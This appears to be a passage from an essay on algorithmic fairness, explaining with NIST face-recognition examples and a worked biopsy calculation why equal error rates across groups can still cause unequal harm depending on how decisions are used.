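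The same gap in error rates can favor a group in one use and harm it in another, because some errors benefit the person concerned. NIST gives the example of a casino that uses face recognition to spot big spenders, where a false match might get an ordinary visitor free hospitality. At a sports arena, a false match with a banned person could get a visitor thrown out. A missed match is a nuisance for an employee at a locked door but helps someone applying for a visa under a false name.

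A simple formula makes the role of the decision explicit:

average harm per person = π × (1 − TPR) × harm of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × harm of a false alarm

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 for both younger and older patients, and 10% of each group has the disease. A miss does 10 units of harm in either group. A false alarm leads to a biopsy, which does 1 unit of harm to a younger patient and 4 to an older one, who is more likely to have complications. The average harm per patient is 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29 for younger patients and 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56 for older ones. The model's accuracy, error rates and precision are identical for the two groups, but its errors do almost twice as much harm on average to older patients. A higher threshold for older patients might be fairer, although it would make the error rates unequal.

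This objection is decisive against inferring fairness from equal scores alone, but weaker against measuring gaps in accuracy. Better information about a group generally allows better decisions for it, so a large gap is a reason to look for harm. Developers also often don't know how others will use a model, and nobody can add up the harms of decisions that haven't been made yet, but developers can measure accuracy by group in advance.

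The formula also requires someone to put a number on each harm, and people will disagree about the numbers. A wrongful arrest is hard to compare with a missed suspect, and the two errors harm different people. But choosing a threshold already involves such a comparison. A police force that uses a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9 has accepted more false suspects in return for more correct matches, even if no one has written down how many false suspects one correct match is worth.
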